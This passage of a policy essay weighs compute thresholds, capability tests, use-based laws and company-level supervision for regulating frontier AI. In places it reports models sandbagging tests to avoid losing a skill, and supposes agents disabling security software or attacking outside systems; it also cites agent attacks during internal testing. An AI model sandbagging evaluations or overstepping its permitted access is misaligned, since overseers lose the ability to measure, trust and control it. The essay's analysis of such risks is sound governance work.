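Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a first filter. This answers the criticism well for Falcon, because testing a weak model wastes only some time and money, but poorly for a strong model below the threshold, which nobody would have to test.

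### Why compute is a worse guide than it was

The laws date from a time when developers improved their models mainly through bigger pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress now comes from other sources, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that such a shift could cause the laws to fail.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the clearest case. They use more inference compute, and neither California nor the EU counts this towards its threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute a developer could save this way, and by building on existing models:

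| Method | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute | About 100-fold |
| Using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute on maths or coding | 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold |
| Distillation and similar ways of learning from an existing model | Up to about 10-fold |
| Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | 20% to 76% |

These figures are rough because the experiments behind them had other purposes. But they imply that a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, could sometimes match one trained with 10^26 if it used several hundred times more computation per answer. That would be too expensive for a company running a chatbot with millions of users, though a criminal attacking one bank might be willing to pay for it.

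Inference compute is hard to count in advance because the developer doesn't know how long each customer will run the model. The supply of it is also growing quickly. According to a November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

With distillation, a developer can train a large model above the threshold, then use its answers to train a small one below it. The small model may keep much of the dangerous skill while being cheaper to run and easier to copy.

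#### What counts as training?

After pretraining, developers improve a model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the computing power used in pretraining, because the later stages usually added about 1% and at most about 14%. That advice is now outdated. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing power as pretraining.

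Whether a law covers a model can depend on whether it counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. If a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and the same again on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. California's SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so it would cover this model. The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its preamble mentions fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Caputo thought regulators would have to interpret that wording quite broadly to cover the source of a reasoning model's abilities.

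The rule of thumb is also unreliable for reinforcement learning. A model may generate thousands of failed attempts, which use computing power but may teach it little. Two honest developers could count those attempts differently and report very different totals.

Dishonest developers could do more to stay below a compute threshold. Toner and Fist compare the problem to American banking, where people split large payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute. But developers already save a lot of money by using less, so ordinary technical progress is probably a bigger problem for the law than deliberate evasion.

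Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. California's threshold would then not cover new models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

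Specialised models need different compute thresholds, if compute is a useful measure for them at all. Heim and Koessler say that AI tools for biology generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler weren't sure that this made sense, because the quality of the data matters more for such tools.

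### How many models are above each threshold?

Nobody has an exact count, because many developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI often has to infer it from a model's test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so an error of that size would put the true figure as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26. An outsider can't tell from this estimate whether the model is above California's threshold.

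The forecasts below come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025).

| Threshold | Count in 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 33 by about the middle of the year, with 22 more uncertain | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 2 in April | About 30 by the start of 2027, and 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 |
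| A tenth of the largest training run so far | – | 14 to 16 new models a year |

Epoch AI's forecast for the start of 2027 is especially uncertain, ranging from 10 models in its cautious scenario to 80 in its aggressive one. In every case, the rules affect fewer companies than models, since one developer may release several.

A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. It also misses more of the dangerous ones, because more efficient training lets developers build them with less computing. Raising the threshold excludes the ordinary models but misses even more of the dangerous ones.

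Hooker would instead let the threshold adjust automatically to the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A relative threshold like the one in the last row of the table would keep a regulator's workload steady. But a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether the law covered its next model, because that would depend on what its rivals trained. A model could also stop being covered because someone had built a bigger one, even though it remained just as dangerous.

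American controls on supercomputer exports show how a numerical threshold can become outdated. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts how officials in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its speed. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to keep raising it. Eventually that way of measuring speed became obsolete, and for several years the controls barely worked.

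Congress could let an agency update the threshold, but the law would have to grant that power clearly. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A law that lets the agency change the number of operations might not let it switch to a better measure, such as capability.

### Testing what a model can do

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a specific harm, such as a criminal taking over a hospital's network. The evaluators break the attack into steps and build a safe imitation of it. They give the model the tools an attacker would have and get past its refusals so that they can measure what it is capable of. They run the test many times and compare the results with what people can do unaided. For biological weapons, where a realistic test would be too dangerous, they might give beginners harmless laboratory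 tasks and see whether those using the model do better than those without it.

The law then needs a threshold. For example, it could classify a model as dangerous if it takes over a certain simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos Preview did this in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show whether either version's true success rate is above or below half. At 95% confidence, the rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the later one. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the earlier version's range would narrow to between 21% and 40%, clearly below the threshold.

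Legislators could also describe the danger in words and leave the test to a regulator. Biden's order covered models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons. This definition describes the actual worry, but two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model meets it. As a compromise, an early version of SB 1047 covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later replaced that test with the $100 million cost threshold.

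A capability threshold doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient, because it measures the dangerous skill directly. It has other faults.

#### Results depend on the tester

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. According to research that Heim and Koessler cite, improvements made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. An evaluator with poor tools may therefore miss a dangerous capability that a criminal with better tools finds a month later. A law can require evaluators to make a serious effort and to repeat the test when better tools appear, but it can't guarantee that they have found the best way to draw out a model's capabilities.

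#### Models may recognise the test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models' growing ability to tell tests from real use. This ability matters even more once a test has legal consequences. In 2024, some of the models tested by the organisation Apollo Research deliberately did worse on arithmetic questions when given a document saying that a high score would lead the developers to remove the skill.

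Evaluators can partly counter this by training a copy of the model on the dangerous task, since the training rewards it for performing well. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a test. Neither method is certain to work.

#### Finding danger is costly

If strict duties apply only after a developer finds a dangerous capability, the developer can gain by not looking hard for one. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. One tests thoroughly, finds the danger and delays its release by three months to build safeguards. The other runs a short test, finds nothing, releases its model and takes customers from the first.

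A compute threshold removes part of this temptation because developers above it must test their models, whatever they expect to find. But it doesn't improve the tests. Better tests require outside evaluators or a regulator that can repeat the work, and penalties for careless testing.

*Legal Considerations* notes that evaluators generally can't measure a model's capabilities until after training, so even a perfect test couldn't trigger rules on how to train it. A thief could also steal the parameters, or the model could break out of its first experiment, before testing is finished.

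### How the EU combines the two

The EU's AI Act uses both measures. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines these mainly by their "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

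| Step | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | A model above 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities | Training compute |
| Notification | The developer tells the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will | Training compute |
| Rebuttal | The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute | Capabilities and other characteristics |
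| Designation | The Commission can add a model that is below the line | Capabilities, size, training data, number of users |
| Duties | The developer tests the model, reduces its risks, reports serious incidents and protects it from theft | Risk assessment and tests |

The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would be presumed dangerous at the first step. Its developer would have to notify the Commission and could then try to show that the model wasn't dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the model best. A small distilled model that was very good at hacking wouldn't be presumed dangerous, but the Commission could still designate it as dangerous.

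Designation works only if the Commission learns about the model. The Act's definition also shares the weakness that Toner and Fist saw in the word "frontier", because a model can stop being among the most advanced without becoming any safer. The compute presumption helps, since a model trained above the 10^25 threshold stays above it however far the frontier moves. But the Commission can change the threshold, and Heim and Koessler read the Act as requiring it to keep pace with the frontier. Raising the threshold would end the presumption for older models that fall below the new level.

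Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models and ordering a developer to fix a model or withdraw it from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

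Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their heavier duties. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, sees the requests as a sign of active enforcement after a year of friendly cooperation.

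It is too early to say whether the office can judge the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit stayed that size and Kumar and Manning's central forecast of 165 models above 10^25 came true, there would be between four and five models per staff member by the end of 2028. Not all of them will be on sale in Europe, but the unit would still have to choose which ones to examine closely.

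The attack on Hugging Face exposed a bigger gap in how the Act covers models before they reach the market. *EU AI regulation enters the "real enforcement" stage* (Gao, 2026, in Yicai) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Benifei wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively, but the Act generally exempts pre-market research and testing, and the attack came from an internal test. Neither a lower compute threshold nor a better capability test would have closed that gap.

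### Which measure should decide what?

Training compute is a reliable enough measure for deciding which developers must notify the government, protect their models from theft and test them. If the law includes a developer by mistake, the unnecessary work is minor compared with the cost of training. Deciding whether a developer may release a model requires a better measure, because a model that is expert at hacking can take the same compute to train as an ordinary chatbot.

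A capability test can justify much stricter rules, mainly when it shows that a model can do something dangerous. If a model takes over a well-defended network in front of independent witnesses, regulators don't have to infer that ability from the compute used to train it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the evaluators may have used the wrong tools or the model may not have used its full ability. If the model fails, the law should therefore spare the developer expensive safeguards for now, but still require it to test again and report incidents.

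The regulator also needs a power like the EU's to designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. It can use that power on a closed model after release, because the developer can still add safeguards or switch the model off, but it is too late once an open-weight model has been published. A law could therefore set a lower compute threshold for developers who plan to publish their parameters, so that they have to test smaller models too.

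## Why regulate uses rather than models?

A law on uses covers an activity such as hiring, lending or surgery, whichever model the employer, bank or hospital has bought, so regulators don't need a way to identify dangerous models. Supporters also argue that the danger mostly comes from the activity, since the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

### Motors, blenders and bombs

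Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and co-founder of Coursera, made the best-known version of this argument in TIME in August 2024, when SB 1047 was about to reach Governor Newsom. An electric motor can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng thinks it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor. A motor manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will put its product in a bomb, so holding it responsible for the bomb would require something it can't do.

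In a statement to the Senate, Ng gave examples of what to regulate instead of models. Medical devices and self-driving cars should be safe, and underwriting software should not discriminate. Legislators can work out what they want from each of these products, which is much harder for a technology with thousands of uses.

The motor comparison works well for most of what AI does, but less well when the component supplies most of the dangerous ability. A model that can break into a company's network by itself contributes nearly everything to the attack, whereas a motor contributes little to a bomb compared with the explosive. Governments sometimes control general-purpose equipment for this reason. International export rules cover some of the electronics that drive very fast motors, because the same electronics can run the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The final text of SB 1047 also required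 only reasonable care, not the guarantee that Ng considers impossible.

### When a harmless request serves a harmful plan

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton sceptics who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", had made a more technical argument five months before Ng's article. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that a model usually can't determine whether a request is dangerous, because that depends on facts missing from its input.

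Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline at work, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't have to show the model. The model therefore couldn't refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write honest ones.

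The same problem arises with biological weapons. Someone building one needs to obtain materials, grow cells and avoid infection, and most questions about these steps are ordinary biology. A model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user's purpose.

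They would therefore put most defences where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would still give developers some responsibility, and suggest that anyone who hosts a model should monitor and report misuse, because an investigator reviewing hundreds of requests from one account can see a pattern that no single request reveals.

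AI agents have weakened this argument. In 2024 a model typically wrote the email and a person did the rest. An agent can now choose the victim, write the email, build the fake web page and copy the stolen files, so it has much more evidence of what the user is doing. A careful criminal can still split the work between several accounts or models.

The 2024 essay also said that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws. That is out of date, because open-weight models can now turn security fixes into working attacks. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were calling cyberattacks an urgent risk, partly because agents can carry them out autonomously. They still want to defend against specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, instead of relying on making models safe in general.

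Context matters for ordinary failures as well. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) describe a system they built to value companies in the style of a well-known finance professor. The professor gives the same answer all day if nothing has changed, but only about two thirds of the system's valuations fall within 7% of their average. That much variation might be welcome from a program that designs houses but not from one that gives financial advice, so Dhar and Sedoc want rules on how much variation is acceptable for each use. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that no test before release can show what a system will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet, and recommends evaluating systems continuously in real use.

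### A proposal with five tiers

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, turns these arguments into a scheme for legislators. The duties grow with the danger of the use:

| Tier | Example | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| General conversation | Open-ended chat | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, a published policy on acceptable use, and a way to report bad answers |
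| Low-risk help | Drafting and summarising | Simple disclosure and basic care with data |
| Decisions about people | Sorting job applicants or screening loans | A written risk assessment, human oversight, and a record of the model's origin and tests |
| Safety-critical work | Advising doctors or running a power grid | Testing for that particular use, monitoring, incident reports and sometimes official approval |
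| Hazardous tools | Imitating a voice to get past a bank's security checks | Use only by verified people in licensed facilities, and a ban if the main purpose is illegal |

Regulators would enforce the rules through the services that commercial products depend on: app stores, cloud and AI platforms, payment systems, and insurers. An AI tool that couldn't get listed, take payments or get insurance would struggle to reach many customers.

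This is a sensible way to deal with businesses, and the middle tiers would stop a lot of everyday harm. But the top tier is less of an alternative to model-based regulation than the article's title suggests. Using Claude Mythos to break into networks would presumably belong in that tier, but someone has to discover that a model can do this before anyone can restrict it, and that requires the same tests as a model-based law. The enforcement points also miss anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, because they don't need an app store, payment or insurance.

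### Rules on conduct

Ball's distinction between uses and conduct matters because the two kinds of rule apply at different times. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans. Under a use-based law, the bank might have to test the software, warn applicants and let them appeal to a person, even if nothing has gone wrong. Under a conduct-based law, the bank would be penalized if it discriminated, whether it used a frontier model or a clerk with a spreadsheet.

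The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) prefers rules on how people use AI to rules on how developers build models. It compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but it has no special rules for making hammers. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would find it easier to obey existing laws than new ones.

Existing law already covers many uses of AI. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. Congress passed it in 1996, long before hospitals used language models, but it still protects patients' records from careless AI companies. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, argues for trying such laws first. Neely (2026), in *AI regulation*, argues that this year's incidents, such as an agent reading files without permission, fall under existing laws on computer misuse,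 negligence and disclosure.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, think Congress has relied on old laws for too long. They compare the result to software that programmers keep patching instead of rebuilding, so that each new feature is harder to add than the last. The export controls on Anthropic's models show the problem, because officials had to use a law about foreigners to address a worry about hacking. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency.

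Conduct rules have a more basic weakness against catastrophe because they mostly work through fear of punishment. That fear does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die or a hacker protected by a foreign government. A company can also cause great harm without the intent that many criminal laws require.

### What use-based laws have required

A rule on frontier models affects a handful of developers, whereas a rule on using AI in hiring can affect every employer. Hyperdimensional discusses the view that rules on uses often cover far more than rules on models, even though they sound less burdensome because they leave most AI alone. Legislators in Brussels, Denver and Austin have all faced this problem.

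#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is intended for certain areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing, border control, and the running of essential services such as power and water. The category also includes AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. The supplier of a high-risk system must assess its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, and design it so that people can oversee it. The business using the system must assign competent staff to oversee it.

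None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the first group of systems in August 2026 and to the products a year later, but in July an amendment moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported. A major reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. The Act's rules on general-purpose models are already in force, though they were added later in the drafting. Industry also lobbied for the delay, but standards for hundreds of different products were always likely to take longer to write than rules for a few dozen models.

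#### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law. It would have required businesses to take reasonable care that high-risk systems didn't discriminate against protected groups, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, about six weeks before the old law was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

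The replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on informing people about decisions that affect them, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a business must give notice before it uses AI for an important decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education or medical care. If the decision goes against the person, according to Yam News, the business must explain the decision and the technology's part in it within 30 days, and say how to ask for a human review. The person can also correct wrong data. Developers must tell their business customers what the software is for and where it fails.

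Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the office must usually give a business 60 days to correct a violation. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that individuals can't sue and that many of the industries most likely to use such software are exempt. Businesses, by contrast, want more protection from enforcement. The attorney general has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) points out that this promise isn't binding. The Chamber wants at least a year between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect.

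Officials also had to decide how much the AI must influence a decision before the law applies. If a manager reads every application but sees the AI's ranking first, did the AI influence the decision? In August the attorney general's office consulted on a low threshold and a high one.

Colorado's new law covers only technology that processes personal data, according to the General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law could help someone if an AI system wrongly refuses them a mortgage, but it doesn't apply to a model that attacks a power company.

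#### A job advertisement in Texas

Texas HB 1709, a bill introduced in December 2024, shows how a use-based law can reach trivial tasks. It would have covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a decision that significantly affected someone's access to things like employment, housing and credit. Businesses using such a system would have had to write an impact assessment and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

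Suppose a family firm with a few restaurants asks a chatbot to write an advertisement for a cook. The chatbot suggests "energetic recent graduate", which could put off older applicants. It probably didn't play a substantial part in deciding who had access to the job, but a cautious lawyer might tell the firm to write the assessment anyway, which would take longer than writing the advertisement. The case for an assessment is stronger if the AI also chooses who sees the advertisement, and stronger still if it ranks the applicants. The EU's AI Act handles this better because it lists targeted job advertising and the filtering of applications as high-risk, so drafting the text alone is probably outside the category.

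HB 1709 exempted businesses that met the federal definition of a small business, which varies by industry. The limit for ordinary restaurants is about $11.5 million in yearly sales, which a company with a few busy locations can exceed.

HB 1709 didn't pass, and Texas instead enacted HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and mostly regulates conduct. It prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime, among other things. An unequal outcome isn't enough to prove intent. The restaurant firm doesn't have to write an assessment under this law, but an applicant rejected because of a carelessly designed algorithm gets less protection than HB 1709 would have given.

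### Three catastrophes

These laws deal mainly with unfair decisions, so their record is weak evidence of whether a use-based law could prevent a catastrophe. That depends on whether the law requires anyone to act before the harm is done.

#### A criminal seeking a weapon

Someone who wants to build a biological weapon won't register as a user of high-risk AI or write an impact assessment. Making such a weapon is already a crime in the United States, with a maximum sentence of life in prison, so a new offence would add little.

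A use-based law could still help stop the criminal when they need something from a law-abiding business. The first such business might be the AI platform, if the law required it to check the identity of customers asking for advanced help with biology, though the criminal could avoid that check by using an open-weight model. The next is the company that sells the DNA or the laboratory equipment. If the criminal gets past the seller, only the police can stop them.

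#### An agent that ignores its operator

Use-based rules can require many precautions that a model's developer can't take. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to keep its appointment system running. The agent finds that the security software slows the system down and tries to switch the software off. A rule for hospitals could require them to give the agent access only to the systems it needs, make it ask a person before such changes, and keep a record of its actions that staff can check. These precautions would help whichever model the hospital had bought. The developer couldn't take most of them because it doesn't know how the hospital's network is arranged.

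But a law that sorts systems by their purpose can miss an agent that stops following its purpose. A travel agency's booking agent would be in one of the lowest tiers of the IEEE Spectrum scheme. If it began attacking other companies' computers, the harm would be unrelated to travel. Strict rules for hospitals and power companies would protect some of its possible victims, but nobody would have had a duty to contain the agent.

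Kapoor and Narayanan would address this by making companies liable for what their agents do. This rule would cover every industry at once and give the travel agency a reason to limit its agent's access. Like all liability, though, it is limited by what a company can pay, and a travel agency couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

#### A failure before release

Use-based rules are weakest when the developer has no customers yet, as in the attack on Hugging Face. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) notes that the summer's attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States also came from research and testing.

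Authorities did use existing law to investigate OpenAI. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of states, and separate inquiries in four states, including California and Florida. They warn that calling the agents "rogue" may help the company's defence, because it distracts from how managers designed the test. The inquiries support Neely's claim that old laws can deal with new incidents, but they all began after the attack, and an inquiry would be little use after a catastrophe.

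Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this point, writing that in "AI as Normal Technology" they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky uses "behind closed doors", and MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the protocols for AI experiments. Both proposals would bind developers before they sell anything, which people who say "regulate uses, not models" usually oppose.

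### Defences that don't depend on the model

Supporters of use-based rules have a good answer to the first scenario, in which a criminal avoids American rules by downloading a foreign model. The criminal still has to get hold of DNA or find an unpatched computer, and a defence at that point works against every model, including those no government controls. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) says that protecting the industries that use AI is as important as managing frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't do it alone.

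To see the strength of this argument, suppose a model's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and DNA suppliers stop 80% of dangerous orders.

| Attempts that get through | Closed model | Open-weight model with its safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the model only | 10% | 100% |
| Screening by DNA suppliers only | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 2% | 20% |

Screening is the only protection against misuse of the open-weight model. For the closed model, the two defences together fail a tenth as often as screening alone. The 2% failure rate is optimistic because it assumes that the two defences fail independently, and a model capable enough to help design a weapon might also help disguise the order.

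Suppliers screen orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. This screening has large gaps. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that they had disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 suppliers, 36 of which sent them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After a software update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Suppliers can close gaps like these, but a criminal needs to find only one supplier that hasn't. American screening rules issued in 2024 applied to buyers with federal research funding, which a terrorist is unlikely to have.

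Software has a similar problem, because a repair protects only the computers that install it. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack. The attack came two months later and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, largely because they hadn't updated their machines. Maintainers are now much further behind, with thousands of flaws found by Anthropic's project waiting for repair.

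Model safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model during the July attack because the American ones refused to help. Platformer reports that frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. A law that pushed developers towards blunter refusals would worsen this problem, whereas one that required them to give verified defenders access would reduce it.

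Defences outside the model can replace rules on models only as far as people can list the dangers in advance, because screening and patching each deal with a known route to harm. Kapoor and Narayanan think society can identify the serious routes and guard them one by one, and reject the assumption that an uncontrollable agent would create an endless list of new ones. People who fear a loss of control doubt that anyone can complete the list before a more capable system finds a route that isn't on it.

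Even a partial list depends on knowing what the newest models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recommend testing models to find this out, so that the people who run the defences get early warning. They would put outsiders in charge of the testing, because finding a danger can hurt the developer. But outsiders can give a warning before release only if the developer chooses to give them access or a law requires it.

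## Could the law regulate the companies instead?

Rules on models require identifying the dangerous ones, and rules on uses do little about a developer that has no customers yet. A law that regulates the company avoids both problems because its duties can apply to everything a large developer does, from hiring staff to running experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan made the main case for this approach in 2025, though they would keep some rules on models and uses.

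### Supervising developers like banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier, and they expect that list to change much more slowly than the companies' training methods. Legislators who know little about AI can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training compute.

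American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, but they supervise many banks as whole companies. Nothing a manufacturer does after shipping a pill will usually make it more dangerous, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A model on a developer's servers stays safe only while the developer monitors it, blocks new jailbreaks and keeps intruders out.

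The comparison suits closed models better than open-weight ones, which a developer can't protect after publishing. Supervision can also fail. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them.

Some dangers, such as a stolen training method or a saboteur on the staff, come from the company rather than any one model. Legislators can address these by requiring the company to guard its secrets and vet its staff. Writing a rule for each dangerous algorithm would be difficult, because legislators don't know in advance what such algorithms will look like, and a precise description might give the secret away.

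Internal use is another example. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. The danger depends on the model, but also on the other software, strategies and people involved.

Models can be more dangerous together than separately. One might be an excellent autonomous agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, while a weaker one has that information but can't act on it. Dozens of small models working together could also be as dangerous as a large one, even if each is below a compute threshold. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents sharing what they had found.

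A company-wide rule also makes it less important to define a "new model". Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and give them new tools, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found, and report separately before a decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk.

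### Four hard cases

A spending trigger and a compute trigger fail in different places:

| Case | Compute trigger of 10^26 FLOP | Spending trigger of $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| A small firm cheaply trains a dangerous model | Misses it | Misses it |
| A large developer distils its best model into a small one | Misses the small model | Covers it, because the law covers the company |
| A developer splits its research between two subsidiaries | Covers whichever one trains a large model | Covers both if the law adds their spending together |
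| A large developer publishes a model's parameters | Covers the developer but not the people who download the model | Same |

Small firms are the hardest case. Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous capabilities may eventually spread to many companies behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer. If there were only a few such companies, a second set of entity-based rules could cover them. If there were thousands, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. A power to designate individual models, like the EU's, would help with small firms that officials know about.

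The main advantage of covering the company is that a large developer can't escape its duties by distilling its model into a smaller one. But if another company distils the same model for a few million dollars, neither trigger covers it.

Subsidiaries are a smaller problem, because American law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one. There are so few frontier developers that an attempt to split one up would also be obvious. The drafting still matters. California's law covers companies that control each other "directly or indirectly", but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, refers only to control through an intermediary. Read literally, the bill leaves out subsidiaries the parent owns directly, which is presumably a mistake.

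Either trigger can require a large developer to test an open-weight model before publishing it, but neither can stop people who download the model from removing its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would treat releasing a model's parameters as a possible "substantial modification", so a developer that had already reported on a closed model might have to report again before publishing its parameters.

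### What three states have enacted

California, New York and Illinois all use both compute and revenue as triggers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it becomes a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that combining a compute trigger with duties on the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step.

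SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm counts only if a model gave expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased parameters, internal governance, and the danger that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. This partly addresses SaferAI's complaint that outsiders can't distinguish a sensible update from a weakening of commitments. The developer must also send the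 state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

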